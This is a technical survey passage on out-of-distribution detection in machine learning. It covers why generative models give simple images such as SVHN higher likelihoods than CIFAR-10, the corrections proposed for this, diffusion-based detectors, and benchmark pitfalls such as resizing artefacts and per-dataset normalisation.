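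Schirrmeister and colleagues reached a related result in the same year. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) reports that Schirrmeister's group found that flows built from fully connected networks can detect OOD images better than flows built from convolutional networks, which are designed to exploit relationships between nearby pixels. The success of the masked autoregressive flows on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN fits this finding well.

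I would treat entropy and local correlations as parts of the same explanation. The entropy difference determines how many fewer bits simple images can need, and a flow achieves most of that reduction on images from another dataset because it predicts pixels from their neighbours. The entropy difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is the same for a full-covariance Gaussian, but the Gaussian penalizes the unfamiliar SVHN images so heavily that it correctly rates them as less likely.

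Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the latent distribution was the cause instead. Images of clothes form separate clusters, and an invertible function that maps them all to a single Gaussian must leave some high density in the gaps between clusters. They trained Glow on just the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, once with a single Gaussian as the latent distribution and once with two, one for each class. Using two Gaussians raised the negative log-likelihood of MNIST from about 1,372 to 2,680, making the digits much less likely. However, a single-Gaussian model trained on trousers alone still gave MNIST a negative log-likelihood of only 1,792, and one trained on sneakers alone gave it 1,595. Neither model had separate clusters of trousers and sneakers to combine, so clusters can explain only part of the effect.

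### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

These explanations all describe images by their pixel values, but the same images can be represented in other ways. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that the choice of representation alone can make likelihood fail. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, this can happen even with a perfect model.

The reason is the change-of-variables rule that flows rely on. If $y = g(x)$ is an invertible re-description of the data in one dimension, then

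$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

Stretching the scale around a point lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. Suppose image A has twice the density of image B, and a new scale stretches the region around A fourfold but leaves the region around B unchanged. A now has half the density of B. The images are unchanged and no information has been lost, but a detector that flags low density would rank them in the opposite order.

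Replacing each of the 3,072 numbers with its percentile under the standard Gaussian re-describes the Gaussian example in the same way. The ID data now fill a cube evenly, so every point in the cube has the same density, and the data with standard deviation 0.9 no longer score higher than the ID data. The AUROC rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the data are the same and the model is still perfect. Using the typical set doesn't avoid this problem, because that set is also defined by density, and every point in the cube is typical in the new coordinates.

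This is a mathematical fact that needs no experiment, but it doesn't predict that SVHN will get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. It does clarify the entropy identity, because the divergences in that formula are the same in any coordinates but the entropies change. The entropy term that causes the problem therefore depends on how people happen to store images.

### How general is the failure?

Generative models newer than those in the 2018 experiments have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity dramatically affects its likelihood under a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found a bias towards simple images in rectified flows, the method behind image generators such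 as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. The CIFAR-10 test images with the highest likelihoods were plain pictures that compress to small files, while those with the lowest were intricate. They only compared images within one dataset, so their result doesn't show that the model would rate SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

Nor is the problem confined to pictures. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a generative model on two-second segments of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. With 19 channels and 100 measurements a second, each segment has 3,800 numbers, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image. They made OOD data by altering the test recordings in controlled ways, so each altered segment has an unaltered twin. These are the AUROCs for raw likelihood:

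| Change to the recording | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing fast activity | 0.461 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Raising the sampling rate | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| Removing slow activity | 0.475 | 0.445 | 0.367 |
| Shuffling channels | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.823 |

The first two changes make the model's input smoother, and the model assigns it a higher likelihood as the change becomes more severe. At the strongest setting of the first, the detector is wrong almost every time. Shuffling the channels leaves each signal as complicated as before but breaks the usual relations between channels, and likelihood detects this change fairly well. It works better still, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, when the voltages are measured against a different reference electrode or set of electrodes. The segments with the highest likelihood in the unaltered data were completely flat, the EEG counterpart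 of a plain grey image. Training on more data made the failure on the resampled recordings worse.

This comparison uses the same recordings and changes only their smoothness, so it gives cleaner evidence than any pair of image datasets. SVHN and CIFAR-10, for example, differ in many ways at once.

The failure was rare when Kim and colleagues ran NICE, a simple early flow, on 47 tabular datasets from a standard anomaly-detection benchmark. Raw likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5 on only one of them, a yeast dataset on which most of the 13 competing methods also scored below 0.5. Its average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of all the methods. NICE's volume term is the same for every input, like that of the constant-volume Glow, so a constant volume term can't be enough to cause the failure.

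They give two reasons for the difference. One is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. Under their assumptions, the entropy effect grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it does in the Gaussian example. With 10 dimensions instead of 3,072, data with standard deviation 0.9 gain only about 1 nat, and the AUROC is about 0.37, which is below chance but well above zero. Kim and colleagues checked this on images by reducing them to progressively fewer components before training. On CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30, which is still worse than chance. Having fewer dimensions therefore makes the reversal milder but does not remove it.

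The other reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. They estimated how many numbers are needed to describe the variation in each dataset. For MNIST, SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, this was at most 2% of the number of pixel values, while for the four tables they list as examples it was between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. A flow therefore has much less to gain on tables from guessing one value from the others. Anomalies in tables may also be more scattered than normal rows, in which case the entropy difference would help the detector instead of hurting it.

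## What does a generative-model detector show by passing the standard pairs?

Raw likelihood fails on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and FashionMNIST vs MNIST, so after 2018 these two pairs became the tests that every new score for generative models had to pass. Researchers soon proposed at least five repairs that keep the likelihood but correct it, so that SVHN images, for example, no longer score higher than the CIFAR-10 training images. A repair designed around a known failure will usually fix that failure, so testing it on the same pairs reversed, and on pairs where the original explanation doesn't apply, is more informative.

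### How the repairs work

The likelihood ratio, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs two generative models. One learns the training images. The other, the background model, learns copies of them with randomly altered pixels, which spoil the objects but keep much of the general look. The score is

$$\text{LR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x)$$

and a low value means OOD. Suppose an image consists of a background and an object that are independent of each other. Each log-likelihood is then a sum of a background term and an object term. If both models predict backgrounds equally well, the background terms cancel and only the object terms are left. This was the generative method that scored 0.994 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST in van Amersfoort and colleagues' comparison. The cancellation depends on how many pixels are altered. With too few, the two models are nearly identical,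 and with too many, the background model no longer knows the backgrounds.

Serrà and colleagues subtract the size of the compressed image file. If $L(x)$ is that size in bits, their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

and a high value means OOD. A compressor amounts to a crude model of images in general, with probability $2^{-L(x)}$ for each image, so this is also a likelihood ratio. It needs no second network, but Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, point out that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

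Choi, Jang and Alemi's repair is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It takes several separately trained models and penalises disagreement between them:

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \text{mean}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - \text{var}_\theta\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

A low WAIC means OOD, because the models should agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, the average SVHN house number has a higher log-likelihood than the average CIFAR-10 test image by 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 2,280 nats per image. The variance penalty has to be larger than that for house numbers to score lower. If the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN would be enough, only about 1% of a house number's log-likelihood. Small differences in training could therefore decide whether WAIC passes.

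The typicality test measures how far an image's negative log-likelihood is from the entropy, which is estimated as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The test misses any OOD image whose negative log-likelihood is close to that average, whatever the image shows.

Density of states estimation (DoSE), from Morningstar and colleagues, applies the same idea to several statistics at once. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the latent density and the volume term. DoSE estimates how each statistic $T_j$ is distributed over the training images, writes that density as $q_j$, and adds up the logarithms:

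$$\text{DoSE}(x) = \sum_j \log q_j\left(T_j(x)\right)$$

An image with any unusual statistic gets a low score. This can help on SVHN, where Glow's volume term is unusually high.

### The same datasets in both directions

Two papers report results for these repairs. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) takes its results from earlier work, including the paper that introduced DoSE. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports its own runs of four of the five. Each cell below gives the AUROC from *GEPC*, then the one from *EigenScore*. The complexity scores here use the likelihood of a diffusion model.

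| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 / – | 0.819 / – | 0.028 / – | 0.520 / – |
| Complexity | 0.921 / 0.540 | 0.080 / 0.625 | 0.972 / 0.755 | 0.519 / 0.552 |
| WAIC | 0.143 / 0.760 | 0.802 / 0.978 | 0.139 / 0.793 | 0.532 / 0.476 |
| Typicality | 0.870 / 0.714 | 0.970 / 0.957 | 0.982 / 0.773 | 0.548 / 0.558 |
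| DoSE | 0.955 / 0.752 | 0.962 / 0.911 | 0.997 / 0.808 | 0.571 / 0.504 |

WAIC fails on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in one collection and does moderately well in the other. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, DoSE scores 0.995 in one and 0.456 in the other. A single published AUROC for a repair is therefore weak evidence about the method itself. This also applies to the likelihood ratio's 0.064 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which might have been much higher with a different background model.

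Typicality and DoSE work in both directions in both collections, but the complexity score in *GEPC* does not. Raw likelihood in the same table scores 0.091 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.990 on the reverse, so subtracting the file size made the detector succeed on the first test but fail on the second. Over all nine pairs in that table, the subtraction lowered the average from 0.652 to 0.459.

For example, suppose a generative model needs half as many bits as the compressor for every image. Then $S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}L(x) - L(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}L(x)$, so the simplest images always get the highest OOD scores. The detector flags SVHN when the training images are more complicated, but it gives SVHN images the same high scores when SVHN is the training set.

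An easy check for this kind of failure is to test a score on two datasets in both directions and add the AUROCs. If the score ranks the images in the same order whichever dataset is in-distribution, the sum must be 1, because every pair of images in the right order in one test is in the wrong order in the other. The complexity score in *GEPC* gives 0.921 + 0.080 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 0.516 + 0.485 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and 0.028 + 0.972 for SVHN and CelebA, all within 0.001 of 1. In the same table, DoSE's sum for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.917, close to the maximum of 2.

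### When the images are equally complex

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar low-level statistics, so their images are about equally complex. In *GEPC*, subtracting the file size changes the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 from 0.521 to 0.519. The other repairs do little better, and none exceeds 0.571 in either collection. They remove the model's bias towards simple images but don't enable it to recognise unfamiliar objects.

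The best result for a complexity score on this pair is 0.736, which *GEPC* lists for a version that uses models trained on the ID data. The same version scores 0.950 on SVHN. Complexity varies a lot between images within each dataset, so subtracting it can reveal a small difference in likelihood even when the datasets have the same average complexity. The correction can therefore help on equally complex data, but much less than it does on SVHN.

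Bomatter and colleagues tested typicality and DoSE on other datasets and on altered CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that both still inherit biases from the likelihood. Their alternative, Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses a flow to turn an image into noise. For an ID image, the 3,072 numbers in that noise should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN tests whether they have the right overall distribution and whether they are correlated. It can therefore detect a latent image that has ordinary density but still shows the outline of a digit, as Kirichenko and colleagues found in their flows. SITN beat raw likelihood, typicality and DoSE in tests between datasets.

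### Diffusion models have the same problem

Most recent work uses diffusion models. A natural OOD score for them is the reconstruction error, which is how far an image ends up from the original after noise is added and the model removes it. The error should be larger for unfamiliar images, but simple images are easier to denoise, just as they are easier to compress.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derive a formula for this that closely resembles the entropy identity for likelihoods. Let $E_{\text{OOD}}$ be the error on OOD images of an ideal denoiser trained on those images, and $E_{\text{ID}}$ the error on ID images of an ideal denoiser trained on ID images. When the ID denoiser handles both datasets, the difference in its average error is

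$$\Delta = \left(E_{\text{OOD}} - E_{\text{ID}}\right) + M$$

where $M$ is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy OOD images. $M$ is the penalty for using the wrong model and can't be negative. The bracket can be negative, though, and if it outweighs $M$, the OOD images are reconstructed better than the ID ones.

They estimated both terms for SVHN as the OOD dataset and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage from being easier to denoise, so SVHN still had a lower reconstruction error than the ID dataset. This contradicts an argument in *EigenScore* that a denoiser trained on ID images makes systematically larger errors on OOD images. The proof in *EigenScore* compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a detector has to compare one denoiser's errors on two sets of images.

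EigenScore itself measures how uncertain the denoiser is. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image $x_t$, and their covariance describes how they differ. The method takes the three largest eigenvalues of that covariance, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_3$, at several noise levels $t$:

$$m_t(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lambda_k(x_t), \qquad \text{EigenScore}(x) = \sum_t \frac{m_t(x) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

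Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $m_t$ on the training images. DUO combines reconstruction error with a related measure, the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the input. It uses ID images to put both on a common scale, then takes a weighted average.

### Nine pairs, twelve pairs and shared backbones

Papers usually test detectors of this kind on 9 or 12 dataset pairs. *EigenScore* and *DUO* use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, with each as the ID dataset against the other three, which makes 12 pairs. *GEPC* omits the three pairs with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, leaving 9. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) also omits those three but adds Textures as an OOD dataset, which makes 12 again. An average over "12 pairs" can therefore cover either of two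 different sets. None of these sets includes FashionMNIST vs MNIST, which was once one of the two standard tests.

The studies also differ in the diffusion model, or backbone, behind each detector. *EigenScore* and *DUO* train a separate backbone on each ID dataset, although their comparisons run some rival methods on a single model trained on CelebA. The backbone-equated protocol uses one frozen backbone for every method and every pair, trained on CIFAR-10 in the main tests and on CelebA in a second set. It also fixes the preprocessing, data splits and scale of noise levels, and counts how many times each method runs the network. Without these steps, a detector could look better just because it had a better model or more computation.

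With a shared backbone, "in-distribution" means matching a reference set, whatever data the backbone was trained on. The detector collects statistics from the reference set and has to flag images that don't match them. If the backbone was trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference set is SVHN, the detector should flag CIFAR-10 images. A high AUROC then shows that the model's responses can be used to separate the two datasets, but not that the model can detect images unlike its own training data.

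The protocol changes the results a lot. GEPC, a detector that checks whether the model treats flipped, rotated and shifted images consistently, averaged 0.908 on the nine pairs in its original paper, with a CelebA backbone. When the same team tested it under the shared protocol, it scored about 0.75 with CelebA backbones. The added Textures pairs and the matched noise levels may each account for some of the drop. The best method in that comparison was the team's new one, which compares average activations in two layers with those of the reference set. It scored 0.887 to 0.928, depending on the backbone.

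Labels in published tables need checking too. *GEPC* lists raw likelihood among the methods that use a single CelebA backbone. A fixed model gives each image the same likelihood whichever dataset is in-distribution, so its AUROCs before and after swapping the two datasets should add up to 1. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the reported AUROCs are 0.574 and 0.814, which add up to 1.388. These figures are from earlier benchmarks, and they probably came from more than one model.

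A detector can also pass because of how the images were resized. Bomatter and colleagues cite an example from the DiffPath team, whose detector follows the path an image takes as a diffusion model turns it into noise. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA was 0.999 when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to match CelebA, but 0.502 when the CelebA images were shrunk instead. The detector had been responding to the blur that enlargement adds.

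### CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, forwards and backwards

EigenScore and DUO stand out on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. These are the AUROCs that Javid and colleagues report for diffusion-based detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 1.522 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 1.533 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 1.080 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 1.170 |
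| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 1.009 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 1.029 |
| SCOPED | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.999 |

Most of the older methods are near chance, and their sums are close to 1, so their scores hardly depend on which dataset is in-distribution. EigenScore and DUO clearly do respond to the in-distribution data. An earlier generative model also did well here. *GEPC* lists 0.830 for an energy-based model from 2021, which neither *EigenScore* nor *DUO* includes in its results.

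The reverse direction is much harder, and the nine-pair protocol doesn't include it. The 100 training classes cover a wider range of objects, so CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles may differ less from the training data, but none of these papers tests that explanation. DUO's lead over EigenScore in this direction is weak evidence that it is the better detector. With 500 test images from each dataset, an AUROC around 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017, which is slightly larger than the lead.

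A detector's score also depends on how its settings were chosen. Shoushtari and colleagues describe EigenScore as unsupervised, but they chose its noise levels separately for each pair, using validation images that included OOD ones. With one fixed setting, its average over the 12 pairs fell from 0.869 to 0.834. The result on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.884 to 0.869, but the result on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448. DUO's 0.876 is a fairer result because its settings were chosen using ID images and rotated or flipped copies of them.

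DUO scores only 0.544 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, even though faces look much less like CIFAR-100's photographs than CIFAR-10's objects do. When Javid and colleagues used some CelebA images to choose DUO's layer and noise levels, the score rose to 0.769. So the model contained at least some of the information needed to separate the two datasets, but the ID images alone weren't enough to find the settings that extract it.

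Detectors that do well on the standard pairs often do poorly on larger images. DDPM-OOD, a reconstruction-error detector, scores 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but 0.208 when the ID dataset is ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Javid and colleagues used pictures of animal faces as the OOD data for models trained on human faces at 256 × 256 pixels. DUO separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, while EigenScore scored only 0.532.

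## What can visually distinct test sets show?

Most of the standard pairs are far-OOD tests, in which the OOD images differ from the training images in both appearance and content. Their biggest advantage is that there is rarely any doubt that the test images are OOD. For example, nobody needs to check SVHN's about 26,000 test images for frogs or trucks before using them to test a CIFAR-10 model. The advantage is smaller for ImageNet models because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that some of them appear even in datasets of scenes and textures.

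A far-OOD set also serves as a minimum check. If a detector trained on animals and vehicles accepts images of house numbers as in-distribution, there is little reason to trust it with subtler differences. Even *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019), which argues that these benchmarks are badly motivated, accepts that they may have some value as a preliminary check and for diagnosing odd failures.

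The likelihood reversal is an example of such a failure. Raw likelihood's near-chance AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 looks like a weak detector on a hard problem, but its AUROC below 0.1 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN shows a systematic error.

### Blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set called NINCO for ImageNet classifiers, and added 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic images. Each test has 400 images, with the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet photographs. The researchers suggest that a detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%, and a good detector should fail none of them.

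The table shows the percentage of images accepted in four of the tests. The two networks are a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. "Pretrained" means that the network first learned from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
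| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary. At least with a pretrained ViT, ViM and the Mahalanobis score are among the better detectors on NINCO's natural photographs, and the Mahalanobis score with that ViT was the best combination of all. Yet ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant called relative Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Relative Mahalanobis was also the best or nearly the best method on natural images for most networks, so a detector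 that does well on photographs of unfamiliar animals and food may still fail to reject a blank image.

MSP can fail too. With the ConvNeXt that had no pretraining, it accepted 60.5% of the images in one of the other tests. Scores based on the angle between an image's features and those typical of each class did better and had several failures on only 7 of the 26 networks.

A black image is a realistic input, since a camera can break or something can cover its lens. But a detector that wrongly accepts black images may score almost the same on an average over many kinds of OOD image. Suppose a detector accepts an average of 40% of the images across NINCO's 64 natural classes, and we add black images as a 65th class. If it accepts all of them, the average rises only to 40.9%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately. Even a test of single-coloured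 images can be too broad to reveal this failure. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM accepts only 0.5% of the monochrome images but all of the black ones.

### Separating datasets without recognising anything

A detector's failure on an easy test set is more informative than a pass, which may mean very little. Ahmed and Courville showed this with a detector that contains no neural network. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and used the likelihood as the score. Because this detector models pixel values individually, it captures which shades are common but can't represent edges or shapes.

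They measured average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Average precision weights the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall since the previous one:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k \text{precision}_k\,(\text{recall}_k - \text{recall}_{k-1})$$

For example, suppose we rank six images from most to least suspicious, and the three OOD images come first, second and fourth. The precision at those positions is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is about 0.92. A random ranking scores roughly the fraction of images that are OOD.

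These are the results for the pixel mixture, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. iSUN is another collection of scenes.

| OOD dataset | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |

On four of the five sets, the mixture compares well with methods published at the time. TinyImageNet is the most striking case. It contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, as CIFAR-10 does, so the mixture can't be separating the two datasets by what the pictures show.

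Most cropped LSUN images are small patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, which people can easily tell apart from photographs of objects, so the dataset is only an apparent exception. Ahmed and Courville attribute the poor result to the same effect that makes SVHN likely under a CIFAR-10 model, since the patches have a similar mean and less variance. They then ran an edge detector on each image and used the total strength of the edges as the score. This "energy" alone gave an average precision of about 87.5%, so a test set that is hard for one trivial detector can still be easy for another.

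The mixture failed on the kind of test they recommend instead, in which they trained it on nine of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the tenth as the OOD data. Its average precision was 11.2%, while guessing would give about 10%.

This shows that a high score on these sets is no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't prove that a neural network relies on the same cues as the mixture.

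Some of the cues come from an arbitrary choice in how a dataset was stored. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) used Omniglot and SmallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys, as OOD data for models trained on FashionMNIST. Both sets are mostly white, which made them artificially easy to distinguish from FashionMNIST, whose images have black backgrounds. The paper therefore added inverted copies, replacing each pixel value $x$ with $255 - x$, which removes the difference in background without changing the shapes.

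### How resizing leaves traces

When researchers shrink an image from 256 pixels wide to CIFAR's 32, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies only one of the 64. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation can take a weighted average of many pixels, if the software implements them properly.

Suppose the original image shows a fence with thin black and white stripes. Shrinking the image by averaging pixels turns the fence an even grey. Shrinking it by copying single pixels can turn the fence black, white, or into broad stripes that aren't in the original, depending on which pixels the method picks. False patterns like these, and jagged edges, are called aliasing. If the OOD images have aliasing and the ID images don't, a detector can use it to separate the two datasets, whatever the pictures show.

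The popular resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet, which Liang and colleagues released for testing ODIN, contain artefacts. *CSI* (2020), a paper on a detector trained to tell images apart from altered versions of themselves, attributes the artefacts to incorrect resizing and reports that simple input statistics can reveal them. It introduced corrected versions, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), for testing detectors on harder OOD images. Zhang and colleagues later left the original resized sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the artefacts made detection trivial.

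To measure the effect of resizing alone, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) shrank 10,000 LSUN test images in several ways with the same software library. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* gives the results for four detectors. The table shows their FPR95 (lower is better) with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset.

| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
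| MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

The energy score is the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{l_j}$, where the sum is over all the logits $l_j$. The Gram-matrix detector compares the correlations between a network's features on a test image with those on the training images. AMP, which Anirudh and Thiagarajan proposed, describes each image by its difference from randomly chosen training images and measures how much the predictions vary with the choice of training images.

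With nearest-neighbour resizing, the Gram-matrix detector looks almost perfect. With the other three methods, it accepts nearly half of the same photographs and is no better than MSP, a far simpler detector. The Gram-matrix detector uses correlations between features, which capture texture well, and this may be why it benefits so much from aliasing. Every detector in the table did best on the nearest-neighbour version.

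The pattern is similar with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The Gram-matrix detector's FPR95 rises from 38.7% to between 76% and 78%, and the energy score's rises from 52.4% to between 81% and 85%. AMP's FPR95 also rises, from 51.1% to between 72% and 75%, so AMP is less robust to resizing than it appears with CIFAR-10.

Artefacts of this kind may also have helped the pixel mixture. Shrinking an image by averaging pulls pixel values towards the middle, while copying single pixels keeps the extremes, and a model of individual pixel values could detect this difference. But shrinking can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture also scored 96.8% on TinyImageNet images that Liang and colleagues had cropped to CIFAR's size instead.

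### Normalising both groups in the same way

Preprocessing can also reveal whether an image is ID or OOD. The software usually subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from a dataset. Van Amersfoort and colleagues insist on using the ID dataset's values for the OOD images too.

Normalising each dataset with its own mean and standard deviation can make FashionMNIST and MNIST artificially easy to separate. With pixel values from 0 to 1, FashionMNIST has a mean of about 0.286 and a standard deviation of about 0.353, so its black backgrounds become $(0 - 0.286)/0.353 \approx -0.81$. MNIST has a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308, so its black backgrounds become about $-0.42$. Most of every digit image is then a shade that a FashionMNIST background never has, and a detector can separate the datasets by that alone. This normalisation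 would be impossible in real use, because choosing the right statistics for each image requires already knowing whether it is OOD.

Batch normalisation causes a similar problem inside the network. During training, it rescales features using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. If the network still does this at test time, and the batch consists entirely of OOD images, each image's output depends on the others. A single image with very unusual features can then make the whole batch easy to detect. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore use the averages stored from the training set, since a deployed model is unlikely to receive a whole batch of unrelated OOD images. They say that skipping either precaution makes the problem "artificially simple". Later papers have copied both, including *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*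 (2024), which tests its detector on the same two pairs.

### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

SVHN looks nothing like CIFAR-10, even after careful resizing and normalisation. To measure how much detectors depend on appearance, researchers need OOD images that show new classes but otherwise look like the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a set, ImageNet-OOD, for ImageNet.

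The images in ImageNet and ImageNet-21K were collected in the same way, so the other classes in ImageNet-21K could provide OOD images with little covariate shift. Many of those classes overlap with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, however. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed the overlap in several steps, using WordNet, the tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its class names.

The dataset excludes every class above or below an ID class in the WordNet tree, such as "frozen dessert", because ice cream is an ID class. It also excludes everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and doesn't record, for instance, that cattle are herbivores. Another rule covers classes that a network might reasonably treat as familiar. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether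 a cat is a new class or just an unusual animal.

These rules left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each of them with all 1,000 ID classes would have taken about five million manual checks. The researchers therefore compared only classes that share a direct parent in the tree, such as "microwave" and "coffee maker", which reduced the number of pairs to 13,831. They dropped classes people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins. The selection took 20 hours, and a final review for mislabelled images took another six. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no animal or plant classes, though ImageNet has many, so it can't show how a detector handles an unfamiliar species.

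The evaluation covers nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. ReAct and ASH-B modify the network's features before it computes the logits, while KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. Max-Logit takes the largest logit, and Max-Cosine uses an angle instead. OpenImage-O, the comparison set, also contains new classes, but its photographs come from a different source. The last column replaces the ordinary in-distribution images with ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. All figures are AUROCs.

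| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |

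ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where the largest gain over MSP by any detector tested is 0.9 points. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked at the images on which ViM and ASH-B disagree most with MSP. They found that ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures and ASH-B tends to flag pictures containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both kinds of picture than ImageNet-OOD.

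Every AUROC in the last column is below 0.5, so these detectors usually give a cartoon of a familiar class a higher OOD score than an ordinary photograph of a new class. The effect is weakest for MSP.

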